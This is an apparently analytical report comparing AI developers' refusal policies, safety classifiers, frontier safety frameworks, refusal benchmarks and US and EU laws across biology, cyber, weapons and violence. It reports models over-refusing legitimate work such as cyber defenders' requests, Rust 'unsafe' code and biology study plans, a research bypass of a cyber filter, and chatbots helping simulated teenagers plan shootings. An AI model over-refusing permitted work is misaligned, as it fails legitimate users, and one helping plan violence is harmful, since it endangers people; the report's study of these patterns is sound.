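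Two other examples differ in how the model should refuse. When a user asks how to turn a tiny sample of a dangerous agent into a larger amount, the model should decline in a single sentence. When another user asks for the steps to build a large bomb with a remote detonator, the model should decline to give instructions for weapons or explosives but offer to explain how engineers think about remote activation in safe fields such as robotics. OpenAI adds that a hard refusal suits the biology question because the intent is malicious. An innocent reason for the bomb question is also hard to think of, so the difference in treatment probably has more to do with the subject than with the person asking.

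OpenAI is much more relaxed about petty crime. The model should refuse to give tips for getting away with shoplifting, but it should tell a shop owner which methods thieves commonly use. OpenAI accepts that a thief could pose as a shop owner, and handles such misuse by acting against the user's account. That makes sense under the break-even rule, because a stolen jacket costs little and many shopkeepers benefit from the answer. OpenAI is stricter about drug recipes, and the model must not give even a historian the quantities, temperatures or durations for making methamphetamine.

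OpenAI's most restrictive content category, "prohibited content", contains only sexual content involving minors. Instructions for weapons, including bioweapons, are "restricted content", for which OpenAI allows a narrow exception when the user supplies the material and asks the model to transform it. A person who already has a text gains less from a translation of it than from new instructions, although a translation could still help an attacker who cannot read the original.

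The table compares the four domains. For Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, it covers only their frontier safety frameworks, as METR recorded them in December 2025.

| | Biology and chemistry | Cyber | Conventional weapons | Violence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banned outright | OpenAI: any steps towards a weapon. Anthropic: designing weapons | OpenAI: creating cyber weapons. Anthropic: ransomware | OpenAI: detailed steps for making weapons or explosives. Anthropic: designing weapons | OpenAI: facilitating severe violence. Anthropic: facilitating violence |
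| Depends on context | Facts about pathogens and toxins | Attacking a system, which requires the owner's permission | How a weapon works | Fiction, history and news |
| Classifier reroutes requests on Claude Fable | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Frontier safety framework covers it | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI | OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI; Anthropic in a separate compliance framework | None of the five | None of the five |
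| Trusted access at Anthropic | Life Sciences Verification Program | Cyber Verification Program, Project Glasswing | None listed | None listed |

OpenAI and Anthropic both have bans in all four domains, but what they add to those bans differs. For biology and cyber, Anthropic has built dedicated classifiers, which also block requests that the written rules would allow. For guns and violence, it relies on the model's training and on action against accounts.

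### Claude Fable 5 and biology

When Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, it deliberately blocked the model from answering almost all biology questions. A student who asked how cells divide could get an answer from a weaker model instead. Anthropic knew this would frustrate people with legitimate questions and gave several reasons for doing it anyway.

One reason was that Fable 5 outperformed experts on some very complex biological tasks and, in Anthropic's tests, could give a malicious user significant help that was not available elsewhere. Another was that skilled attackers can disguise dangerous work as research. As evidence that such attackers exist, Anthropic cited the US intelligence agencies' 2026 threat assessment, according to which several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes. Finally, Anthropic argued that misuse in biology could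 be catastrophic.

These reasons correspond to the terms of the break-even formula. Help that an attacker cannot find elsewhere means a high *u*, a catastrophe means a high *S*, and the existence of state programmes means *m* is above zero. But Anthropic did not quantify any of them or estimate what honest users lose. The state programmes are also weaker evidence than they appear, because a government with its own laboratories and scientists probably gains less from a chatbot than an amateur does, and it has other ways to get a capable model.

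Anthropic's strongest argument for its near-total block on biology was timing. Its researchers had not yet built a classifier that could separate harmless biology from dangerous biology, so the company could either release Fable 5 with a crude filter or delay the whole model by weeks or months. The block did biologists little harm compared with a delay, which would also have left them with weaker models and would have made everyone else wait. Because Anthropic chose a filter it could build in time, the launch setting is poor evidence of how dangerous the company thinks ordinary biology is.

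The same argument gets weaker as the classifier improves. The rewritten classifier came out on August 7, about two months after launch, and cut biology fallbacks by about 85%. Fable 5 can now help users understand symptoms, interpret lab results and learn biology, and doctors can use it for more clinical tasks.

Professional researchers gained much less because Fable 5 still sent requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to Opus 5, a less capable model. The 85% therefore mostly reflects gains for patients, students and doctors.

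The strictness of the biology threshold matters most to researchers. A patient who asks about a blood test gets roughly the same help from either model, so the patient loses little when the request falls back to the weaker one. A drug developer working on a difficult molecule may need an ability that the weaker model lacks. Anthropic describes biology and medicine as the greatest opportunity for AI to do good, which implies a high *B* for these users. The expected harm would have to be even higher to outweigh that benefit.

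### Claude Fable 5 and cyber

In cyber, Anthropic started with a looser filter than in biology and then tightened it. It gave Fable 5 a much larger safety margin than any of its earlier models. In the month before launch, it moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on the problem. Anthropic was concerned about the underlying model, which it also offered to selected organisations as Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards. It judged that Mythos 5 could find and exploit software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts.

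The classifiers on Fable 5 block clearly harmful requests, such as requests for a chain of exploits. They also block ambiguous ones, such as requests to search a program for security flaws, which defenders routinely make.

Anthropic made the safety margin around these requests so wide for two reasons. As with biology, a cautious filter let it release the model's other abilities to everyone. The margin also protects against jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting around a model's safeguards. Most jailbreaks unlock only one particular behaviour. If the filter also blocks a wide band of harmless requests around the dangerous ones, a user who gets past part of it will usually reach something harmless. At the end of June, nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, meaning one that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour.

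A margin can therefore be worth having even if every request inside it is innocent. The simple break-even rule misses this reason for strictness because it considers one type of request at a time. How much a margin burdens legitimate users depends on which requests are close to the dangerous ones. In cyber, these include ordinary debugging, which millions of programmers do every day.

The bypass that Amazon's researchers found in June shows how far this reasoning can go. They prompted Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an attack. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to weaker models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot, could all find the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the attack code. Anthropic concluded that the bypass had given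 access only to routine defensive work.

Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier to block the technique while US export controls kept the model offline. Because *u* is so close to zero, blocking that behaviour protects almost nobody, and the change interrupted more harmless coding. The best defence of the change is that a technique that works on a harmless task might later be extended to a dangerous one, but Anthropic did not show that this one could be.

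Anthropic has since begun work with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for judging jailbreaks. The draft has four criteria:

- how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools
- how many different attack tasks it unlocks
- how little effort it takes to turn into an attack
- how easily other people could find it

The Amazon technique would score low on the criterion about existing tools, because much weaker models could do the same work. A company using this scale could respond to a trivial bypass without tightening its filter for everyone. But none of the four criteria measures how much damage an attack would do, so a company would have to add severity before comparing a biology jailbreak with a cyber one.

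### What the safety frameworks cover

Anthropic's strictest filters only partly match the dangers in its frontier safety frameworks. Its *Transparency Hub* describes two frameworks. The Responsible Scaling Policy is voluntary and sets out what Anthropic considers best practice. Its thresholds cover the production of chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research, including AI development, but not cyberattacks. Anthropic assesses cyberattacks in its Frontier Compliance Framework, which it published in December 2025 to comply with California's AI law and other regulations. That framework also covers radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and harmful manipulation.

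The division used to be different. METR's comparison table lists cyber operations and all four kinds of CBRN weapon among the threats in version 2.2 of the Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic revised the policy in February 2026, and four months later it released Fable 5 with the company's widest cyber safety margin to date. Leaving cyber out of the voluntary thresholds did not make Anthropic lenient about cyber requests.

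OpenAI sets cyber thresholds in its main framework. In September 2026 it rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the first time it had given a model that rating. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, a model at this level can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. METR notes that a "Critical" rating requires safeguards even during development.

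The biology thresholds differ mainly in whom the model would have to help. G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, sets its threshold at helping a person with only introductory experience of biology develop a weapon. Microsoft grades models on four levels. A model is low risk if it offers only public information about CBRN attacks, medium if it gives some help to an expert working on a known threat, and high if it gives meaningful help to an expert working on a new threat or to someone with a general scientific education working on a known one. OpenAI's "Critical" level in biology covers a model that can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or that can carry out the whole process of making a biological threat without human help once connected to laboratory equipment.

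Meta bases its thresholds on whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack. A model would presumably not qualify if attackers could get the same help from a rival's product. This is sensible for a single company, because withholding something attackers can easily get elsewhere prevents no harm. But if every company reasoned this way, each could point to the others' models, and the level of danger they all accept would rise. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) raise this concern in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* about several companies that measure risk relative to competitors.

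Anthropic's recent models fall between its two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic treats the model as having reached the lower threshold, which concerns known types of weapon. In November, it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold, which concerns new types. Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

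None of the twelve frameworks in METR's comparison covers firearms or individual violence, mostly because frameworks deal with catastrophes and a shooting is too small to count as one. But some companies include harms that are not catastrophic in this sense. Cohere, a Canadian developer, covers child sexual exploitation, insecure code and illegal discrimination, and the chipmaker NVIDIA covers unlawful discrimination at scale.

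Small harms can also add up, as they do in Anterola and colleagues' estimate for cyber. If a model slightly raised the number of assaults among hundreds of millions of users, the total harm could be serious even though each assault would be small in scale. Research could test whether models have any such effect, but a framework limited to single disasters gives a company no reason to investigate it.

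Anthropic tests for violence outside its frameworks, but it does not tie these tests to a capability threshold that would trigger extra safeguards. Its Safeguards team works with external experts to look for weaknesses in how models handle subjects in the usage policy, and the company's adversarial testing includes attempts to get a model to incite violence.

### Trusted access

Through Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program, professionals can use Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with safeguards that permit more biology-related work. The program gives an alternative to users such as virologists whose requests Fable refuses.

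Individual cyber defenders can apply to the Cyber Verification Program for permission to use certain models for legitimate security work. Project Glasswing is for organisations. Anthropic first gave the project's launch partners access to Claude Mythos Preview for defensive work, and later added more than 40 organisations that build or maintain critical software. These organisations can use the model to search their own systems and open-source software for flaws. When Mythos 5 came out in June 2026, only a small number of trusted Glasswing partners could use it. OpenAI launched a specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, in November, according to its *Safety* news page.

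Vetting changes both sides of the break-even calculation by lowering the share of malicious askers and selecting people who gain a lot from an answer. If an answer is worth $10,000 to a professional researcher, as in the earlier biology example, the vetting programme only has to keep the malicious share below about one in a thousand. Checking someone's employer and field of work might achieve that, although a malicious insider with a good laboratory could do far more damage than a typical anonymous user.

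Anthropic lists no comparable programme for research on weapons or violence, though many people could use one. Bomb-disposal instructors need to know how improvised devices work, forensic examiners reconstruct shootings, and terrorism researchers read attack manuals. Most of their questions probably don't need special access, because no dedicated classifier blocks them and a trained model can take a stated purpose into account. A criminologist who asks why a gang uses a certain type of gun will usually get an answer without any verification.

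The gap matters for the few requests that the written rules ban outright. OpenAI's October 2025 Model Spec made the rule on information hazards a hard rule, which even the company's own system messages cannot override. A bomb-disposal school could not get detailed instructions for an explosive device by explaining who it was. The same rule applies to biologists, but a biologist can apply to Anthropic for looser safeguards. A company that wanted to trade off risk and benefit at the same rate in every domain would have to ask whether the school's benefit justifies the cost of another vetting programme. It may well not, since the programme would have so few potential users.

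### How much risk developers accept

To compare exchange rates across domains, an outsider would need to know how much risk a company is willing to accept in each one. Stelling and colleagues looked for this information in the frameworks of twelve companies, using 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each company on each criterion as a percentage and gave supporting quotations and reasons.

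Overall scores were low, ranging from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, so companies could improve a great deal without inventing new practices.

| Part of risk management | Median score | Score with the best existing practices |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
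| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance, which is the maximum risk it will accept, expressed as a probability and a severity. A hypothetical tolerance for biology is a one in 100,000 chance per year that a model contributes to an attack that kills 1,000 people. Many frameworks instead use words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without any measurable condition. Google DeepMind's matching thresholds for cyber and CBRN weapons have this problem. If "severe" meant 100 deaths in one domain and 10,000 in the other, the first threshold would be stricter despite the identical wording.

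Stelling and colleagues want companies to connect their risk tolerance to two kinds of measurement. One tracks the danger, such as how many steps of a laboratory procedure a novice can complete with the model's help. The other tracks the safeguards, such as what share of harmful requests a classifier catches. The company would commit in advance to a level of protection for each level of danger and explain why this keeps the remaining risk within its tolerance. If it did this for both biology and cyber, anyone could check whether it has given the wider safety margin to the right domain.

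The scores have important limits. Stelling and colleagues assessed written commitments, which may differ from what a company does, so a company could run excellent classifiers and still score badly because it had not promised to run them. They also checked whether a commitment was present more than whether it was good, and some of the scoring required judgement. The results predate Anthropic's February 2026 policy revision and the release of Fable 5. Stelling and colleagues suggest that low scores may be natural in such a young field, since airlines and nuclear operators had decades to develop their methods.

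The finding on tolerances is more robust than the exact percentages, because it is easy to check whether a number is missing. Most companies also scored near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks. They tend to start from fixed categories, such as CBRN weapons and cyberattacks, and have no defined process for detecting new threats. A company that never looks beyond its original list is also unlikely to notice if AI starts to make a known harm, such as gun crime, more common.

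## What models refuse when tested in each domain

Researchers test what a model refuses by sending it prompts and sorting the replies. Bugaud (2026) did this for seven kinds of wrongdoing in *Unpredictable Safety*. Models that usually refused to help with human trafficking usually helped design a surveillance system.

Bugaud wrote 20 scenarios for each kind, each in two versions. In one, the user asks the model to identify a harm and recommend protections, and in the other, the user asks for help committing it. Five open-weight models, which anyone can download, answered every version three times, producing 4,200 replies. A judge model scored each reply from 1 to 5 for harmful guidance, and Bugaud counted a score of 3 or more on a harmful request as compliance. Bugaud then repeated the test on five commercial GPT and Claude models through GitHub Copilot, a programming tool that may add its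 own filters.

| Harmful requests about | Compliance, open-weight models | Compliance, commercial models |
|---|---|---|
| Human trafficking | 14.7% | 0.0% |
| Corruption | 21.7% | 0.0% |
| Environmental crime | 24.7% | 3.7% |
| Election manipulation | 25.0% | 0.0% |
| Labour exploitation | 49.7% | 3.7% |
| Scientific fraud | 69.7% | 16.4% |
| Surveillance | 85.7% | 9.4% |

The seven harms don't include biology, cyber, conventional weapons or violence. Bugaud picked them partly because some are clear crimes under US law and others are not, so the 71-point gap is probably wider than it would be for seven harms picked at random. Compliance also varies widely within each kind of harm, which the averages don't show. In labour exploitation, the open-weight models never helped to exploit migrants, but they complied with 84.4% of requests to monitor workers.

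The exact percentages depend on the scoring. If Bugaud had required a score of 4, compliance would have been 56.7% for surveillance and 1.7% for trafficking. The judge, Gemma 3 27B, was also one of the five open-weight models, so it graded its own replies. A second judge model agreed with it on 94.9% of a sample of 140 replies, but no human checked either judge.

The gaps are much smaller for the best-protected models. Claude Opus 4.7 complied with 1.7% of the surveillance requests and with none of the others. If a model refuses nearly all openly harmful requests, any remaining inconsistency must be in how it treats ambiguous and harmless ones.

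### Weapons and violence

In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sent 200 harmful prompts in 14 categories to 16 models, counting versions with and without extended reasoning separately. The models refused 95% of the prompts about violent crime. For "Indiscriminate Weapons", a label that normally means nuclear, chemical and similar arms rather than rifles, the average of the 16 refusal rates was about 71%. Taken at face value, these results mean the models are more willing to help with weapons of mass destruction than with violent crime, which is the opposite of what the companies' rules require.

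There were only 12 violent-crime prompts and 10 weapons prompts. Claude Opus 4.6 refused five of the ten weapons prompts, which is compatible with a true refusal rate anywhere from about 24% to 76%. Testing more models doesn't make up for the small number of prompts, because every model received the same ten.

The category rates also leave out prompts that a provider's filter blocked before the model could answer, so a strict filter can make a model look more permissive. For Claude Opus 4.6, the filter blocked 6 of the 200 prompts. Suppose it had blocked four of the ten weapons prompts and the model had refused three of the other six. Users would have got no help with seven of the ten prompts, but the published refusal rate would be 50%.

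Chatbots did much worse on violence in a test by CNN and the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group. According to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*, researchers posed as 13-year-old boys on ten popular chatbots in late 2025 and pretended to plan school shootings, assassinations and synagogue bombings. Eight of the ten chatbots were willing to help. Claude and Snapchat's My AI refused most of the time. Perplexity and Meta AI helped in nearly every exchange, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests*. DeepSeek told a would-be attacker "Happy (and safe) shooting!", according to CCDH's summary, which is reproduced in beSpacific's *Killer Apps*.

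News reports differ on the size of the test. Desmarais (2026), in Euronews, reports nine chatbots and nine scenarios, while Engadget reports ten chatbots and 18 scenarios. IBTimes UK gives a total of 720 responses, which fits Engadget's numbers at four responses per chatbot in each scenario.

Violence therefore looks like one of the strictest domains in one test and one of the most lenient in the other. The choice of chatbots explains some of the difference, but the prompts probably matter more. One of Li and colleagues' prompts asks where to stab somebody to paralyse them, and the danger is clear from that sentence alone. CCDH's researchers acted out a plan and received help that included identifying targets. A question about where a politician works is harmless without the plan, so the chatbot has to connect the two to detect the danger.

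### Honest users in cyber and biology

All the refusals in *Defensive Refusal Bias* were over-refusals, since the requests came from legitimate defenders in a competition. The models refused 12.2% of requests overall, with rates of 19.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 10.2% for GPT-4o and 6.6% for Llama 3.3 70B. Refusals depended on the type of task as well as the security vocabulary. The models refused 43.8% of requests about making systems harder to attack and 34.3% about analysing malware, but none about reading activity logs.

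Telling the models about the competition or the user's defensive role didn't reduce refusals. The models refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned authorisation and 11.6% of those that didn't. Part of this gap could arise because people explain themselves more when a request sounds suspicious. But when the researchers removed the mention of authorisation from the same requests, the refusal rate fell to 13.7%, so the explanation itself seems to have caused some of the refusals.

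These figures are limited because the researchers identified refusals by searching for typical refusal phrases and counted vague, generic advice as a refusal. The models tested are also from 2024, long before Anthropic put its cyber classifiers on Fable 5.

For biology, *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on 141 protein-design prompts. The prompts come in groups of three that set the same task for different proteins. For example, a user might want a molecule that binds tightly to a human protein, a protein from the tuberculosis bacterium, or a toxin on the US government's list of dangerous agents. Each model answered every prompt five times, and a panel of three other models classified nearly all the answers.

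Refusal rates ranged from under 1% to about 95%, the rate for Kimi K2.6. Prompts about harmless human proteins made up a third of the set, so Kimi K2.6 must have refused more than four in five of them. Grok 4.20 ranked seventh by refusal rate but separated the riskiest proteins from the harmless ones more than any other model did.

Weidener and colleagues measure this separation by subtracting a model's refusal rate for harmless proteins from its rate for the riskiest ones. A high score is good only if the model should refuse the risky prompts, but these all have a legitimate research context. For example, a molecule that binds to a toxin might be the start of an antidote. A separate set of 15 prompts that ask for help making something more harmful is a clearer test. Eight models refused these at least 95% of the time, while Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek V3.2 each refused once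 in 75 attempts.

The cyber and biology studies both tested Llama 3.3 70B. It refused 6.6% of the requests from cyber defenders and 0.6% of the protein-design prompts. It seems stricter about cyber than biology, though the cyber team's broader definition of refusal could explain much of the difference.

### Why a refusal rate does not measure strictness

A refusal rate depends on the mix of prompts as well as on the model's threshold. Suppose a model refuses 90% of harmful requests and 5% of harmless ones in every domain. If 80% of the prompts in a biology test are harmful, the model will refuse 73% of all prompts in that test. If only 20% of the prompts in a cyber test are harmful, it will refuse 22% of all prompts there. The model would look more than three times as strict about biology, although it treats both domains alike.

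Categories with similar names can also have different contents. *Automated Safety Evaluations Across 20 Large Language Models* (Contreras, 2025) puts weapons, hacking, terrorism, drug manufacturing and financial crime into one 25-prompt category, "Illegal Activities", so readers can't tell from its score whether a model is stricter about hacking or weapons. *DUAL-Bench* (Ren, Nakov and Naseem, 2025) lists hacking and financial scams under "Specialized Advice". Li and colleagues also have a "Specialized Advice" category, which had the lowest refusal rate of their 14 categories (47%), but they put the abuse of code tools in a separate category.

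Changing which model acts as judge can change a result as much as a real difference between domains would. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) had three leading models check 5,000 replies against OpenAI's Model Spec. Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1% of them as problematic, while OpenAI's o3 flagged 35.5%. Any two of the judges agreed on roughly 70% to 75% of cases.

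Refusal rates also depend on how a study counts partial answers. In the biology study by Weidener and colleagues, the models declined 30.2% of the time. Adding the replies that left out something substantial, and the few with no usable content, raises the figure to 47.3%. Li and colleagues count a reply as a refusal if it replaces what the user wanted with a safer alternative, even a useful one. Of the refusals they counted, 39% contained this kind of help.

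A model that refuses more harmless requests does not necessarily refuse more harmful ones. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, measured both in 21 open-weight models and found almost no correlation (*r* = −0.032). Airavata-7B refused 40.7% of harmless prompts on one benchmark and still gave unsafe answers to 11.7% of harmful ones. Qwen-2.5-7B had lower rates of both, at 0.8% and 0.16%. The study doesn't separate biology, cyber, weapons and violence, but the same problem would affect a comparison between them. For example, a single refusal rate for biology would hide whether a model was both refusing harmless requests and answering harmful ones.

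Al Hasan and Biswas also found that their judges agreed closely about over-refusal but much less about harmful compliance. Comparisons of strictness should therefore rely mainly on refusals of harmless requests, which also fit the definition of strictness better.

Even an accurate count of refusals is a poor measure of danger if the models differ in ability. In *A Blind Spot in Alignment*, Quan, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave 32 models 631 requests to design toxins, then used software to check whether each proposed protein resembled a real one and was likely to be toxic. GPT-5.2 refused 42.3% of the requests, but 24.1% of the requests still led to a design that passed every check. DeepSeek-V3 refused no requests, and 24.4% led to a design that passed. Ministral-3-8B also refused no requests, but none of its designs passed.

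Across the 32 models, the refusal rate had almost no correlation with the share of designs that passed (−0.05). But the five models that refused more than 90% of requests produced a passing design at most 1.1% of the time. Among the other 27, the models that refused more tended to produce more passing designs, because they were also better at biology. No one made these proteins in a laboratory, so the designs that passed appear dangerous but may not be working toxins. The results still show why a refusal rate can't be used as a measure of *u*, the uplift to an attacker.

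### What a fair comparison would need

A fair test would compare individual requests instead of whole categories. For each prompt, experts would estimate how much an answer would help an attacker, how severe a successful attack would be, how much an honest user would benefit, and what share of askers are malicious. A developer that weighs harm against benefit the same way in every domain should treat two prompts from different domains alike if all four estimates match.

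Some prompts are easy to match for risk. For example, a poisoning and a shooting can each kill one person, and researchers could look for a question about each that gives an attacker the same small amount of help. If a model refused only the poison question, it would be reacting to the subject rather than the risk.

An epidemic has no equivalent among shootings, so researchers would have to match expected harm instead of severity. For example, a biology answer that adds a one-in-a-million chance of a $100 billion attack has an expected harm of $100,000, the same as a firearms answer that adds a one-in-500 chance of a $50 million attack. This comparison is less reliable because it depends on the added chance of an attack, which nobody can measure well. It also assumes that disasters deserve no extra weight.

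The wording and the user's stated purpose would have to be the same in each pair. Researchers would need to test the products people actually use, record refusals, fallbacks and partial answers separately, and use far more than ten prompts per domain. By a standard calculation, an 80% chance of detecting a difference between refusal rates of 20% and 30% requires about 290 prompts in each domain.

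Parts of this design already exist. Weidener and colleagues match tasks closely, but only within biology. Ren and colleagues use 100 harmful prompts in each of 12 categories, each paired with a harmless prompt of the same structure, such as how to make a cake instead of a bomb. However, the prompts appear as text in images that the model has to describe, and the study doesn't match their severity across categories. Linder and colleagues' expert ratings could supply most of the estimates for cyber. None of these studies compares domains with severity, uplift and benign use all matched, though a lesser-known study may have done so.

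### Chosen and accidental differences

Claude's strictness about biology is largely Anthropic's choice. Zhang and colleagues found that Claude 4 Opus refused far more biology requests outright than Claude 4 Sonnet, which they attribute to a classifier that Anthropic had added to Opus. The results from Weidener and colleagues fit this explanation. On their 15 clearly harmful prompts, every Claude refusal came from a filter outside the model. They also found that varying the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model before a conversation, changed the refusal rates of two Claude models by at most 6.7 percentage points, but changed those of three models from other companies by between 26.7 and 86.7 points. A separate filter would explain why the instructions made so little difference to Claude.

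A strict policy on biology can lead to refusals that the developer didn't intend. The classifier on Claude 4 Opus blocked a request for a study plan in synthetic biology, which Zhang and colleagues consider a legitimate educational question. Anthropic chose biology as the classifier's subject and set a cautious threshold, but it probably didn't mean to block study plans.

Meta's Llama 3.3 70B is a better example of an unintended inconsistency. It was the strictest of the open-weight models Bugaud tested, and it refused to help in all 60 of its replies to harmful requests about environmental crime. In the study by Quan and colleagues, it refused none of the 631 requests to design a toxin. Meta's safety framework covers biological weapons, so Meta probably didn't decide that toxins deserve less caution than illegal dumping. More likely, the model learned in training to recognise a crime described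 in plain language but not one described as a protein design problem.

Bugaud suggests several possible causes for such gaps but tests none of them. Models may react to particular words, or refuse more often where their training contained more examples of refusals. They may be stricter about harms that the law clearly treats as crimes, or more willing to help when a request sounds like an engineering problem. In cyber, particular words seem to only partly explain refusals. *Defensive Refusal Bias* tested how well refusals could be predicted, on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. Security keywords and mentions of authorisation together scored 0.57, while a numerical summary of the whole prompt's meaning scored 0.83. The models seem to refuse requests that resemble harmful ones in overall meaning, even when the purpose is defensive.

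A single word can still make a model refuse a harmless request. Zhang and colleagues found that some larger models refused to write code using "unsafe" types in Rust, a programming language in which "unsafe" is an ordinary technical term, while smaller models answered correctly. Refusing such requests protects nobody, so no company would choose this threshold.

Other differences arise because the written rules allow more than one response. When a user wanted to build tools for self-defence, all the OpenAI models that Zhang and colleagues tested refused to explain how to make a gun from household items. Some suggested other ways to stay safe, and others offered no alternatives. The judges found that all these replies complied with the Model Spec. OpenAI had banned the instructions but left the rest of the answer to training.

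Since *Defensive Refusal Bias* came out in March 2026, developers could have known that models may be more likely to refuse a defender who explains their role. A company that finds the same pattern in its current models and leaves it in place has accepted that threshold, even if it never intended to set it.

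## Which harms AI laws single out

The main American laws on advanced AI require large developers to publish a frontier safety framework explaining how they handle "catastrophic risk". The legal definition of that term determines which dangers a company has to assess. The laws do not specify which requests a model should refuse, and the company decides which safeguards to build.

The first of these laws, the California Legislature's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), or SB 53, took effect in January 2026. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a law firm's alert. Illinois followed in July with SB 315, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* reports. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on January 1, 2027, but Illinois gives developers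 another year to publish their frameworks.

### One definition in three states

Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material" risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm has to come from a single incident in which the model does one of these things:

- provides expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon
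- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user

New York's amended text (New York State Senate, 2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* repeat this definition almost word for word. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) argues that the three states have in effect set a national standard, because developers of advanced models will operate in all of them.

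The figure of 50 was probably a political compromise. An earlier draft of SB 53 covered risks of more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to a California State Assembly analysis. New York's original bill set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, according to the Transparency Coalition's *Guide to the RAISE Act*. Both legislatures later chose "more than 50", and neither law's opening findings give a reason.

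The laws also set no numerical threshold for probability. One company could treat a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 as "material" and another a chance of 1 in 100,000, and both could publish frameworks that appear to follow the same definition. Under SB 53, each developer defines its own capability thresholds. The laws therefore set a minimum severity but don't specify how much risk a company may accept.

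All three laws exclude information that is publicly accessible in a similar form, which fits the break-even rule. However, the public source can't be a foundation model, the broad type of AI model behind chatbots. A company can't argue that its help with a nerve agent is harmless because a rival's chatbot offers the same help. This closes a loophole in company frameworks that measure danger relative to competitors' products.

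### The EU's list

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they meet binding duties under the EU AI Act (Future of Life Institute, *Code of Practice Explorer*). Its safety chapter (European Commission, 2025) specifies four systemic risks that every signatory must consider: CBRN, cyber offence, loss of control and harmful manipulation. It gives no casualty or damage figure for any of them, and signatories write their own criteria for acceptable risk.

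The Code applies nearly the same test to biology and cyber. In both, a developer considers whether the model significantly lowers "the barriers to entry for malicious actors" or significantly increases the impact they could achieve. The Code is slightly broader on CBRN, where it covers accidents as well as attacks, than on cyber, where it covers "large-scale sophisticated" attacks.

Conventional weapons and ordinary violence are not among the four risks, but they could still be covered because signatories must also look for further systemic risks. The Code's examples of these include risks from violent content, and its list of capabilities to consider includes "other such weapon acquisition or proliferation capabilities" alongside CBRN. A risk qualifies only if it is specific to the abilities of the most advanced models. Advice on loading a rifle would fail that test because a much weaker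 model can give it.

| | California, New York and Illinois | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths and injuries | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured | No figure |
| Damage | More than $1 billion | No figure |
| Has to be a single incident | Yes | No |
| Biology and chemistry | Expert-level help with a weapon | Making attacks significantly easier or more damaging; accidents |
| Cyber | Cyberattack by the model without meaningful human oversight | Making large-scale attacks significantly easier or more damaging |
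| Conventional weapons | Not listed | Not among the four specified risks |
| Violence | Murder or assault by the model without meaningful human oversight | Not among the four specified risks |
| Other dangers | Extortion or theft by the model without oversight; evading control | Loss of control; harmful manipulation |

Early drafts of the EU list also included infringement of fundamental rights, according to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin. Harmful manipulation stayed on the list, which probably explains why Anthropic's compliance framework covers it even though the three state definitions do not.

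### Helping a person and acting alone

The state definitions treat help with a biological weapon differently from help with a cyberattack or a shooting. SB 53's clause on chemical, biological, radiological, and nuclear weapons covers "assistance". Its clause on cyberattacks and violent crimes covers either one only when a model is "engaging in conduct with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision".

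Suppose a model helps a man plan a shooting at a concert, and he kills 60 people. The number of deaths is above SB 53's floor, but this is not a catastrophic risk under the law because the model did not help with a CBRN weapon, act on its own or evade anyone's control. It would be one if he had killed the same 60 people with a nerve agent made with the model's expert-level help.

Suppose a woman uses a model to write malware and releases it herself. The malware shuts down several hospitals, and 60 patients die. This attack also falls outside the definition, because a human directed it. The definition would cover the attack if an AI agent had chosen the hospitals and attacked them without supervision.

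SB 53 does not define "meaningful" oversight or specify whose oversight matters, so it is unclear how the law treats a case where the woman gives an agent one instruction and leaves it to work for a week. A court might decide that a single instruction isn't meaningful oversight, but then an attacker could take the same attack outside the definition by checking on the agent every hour.

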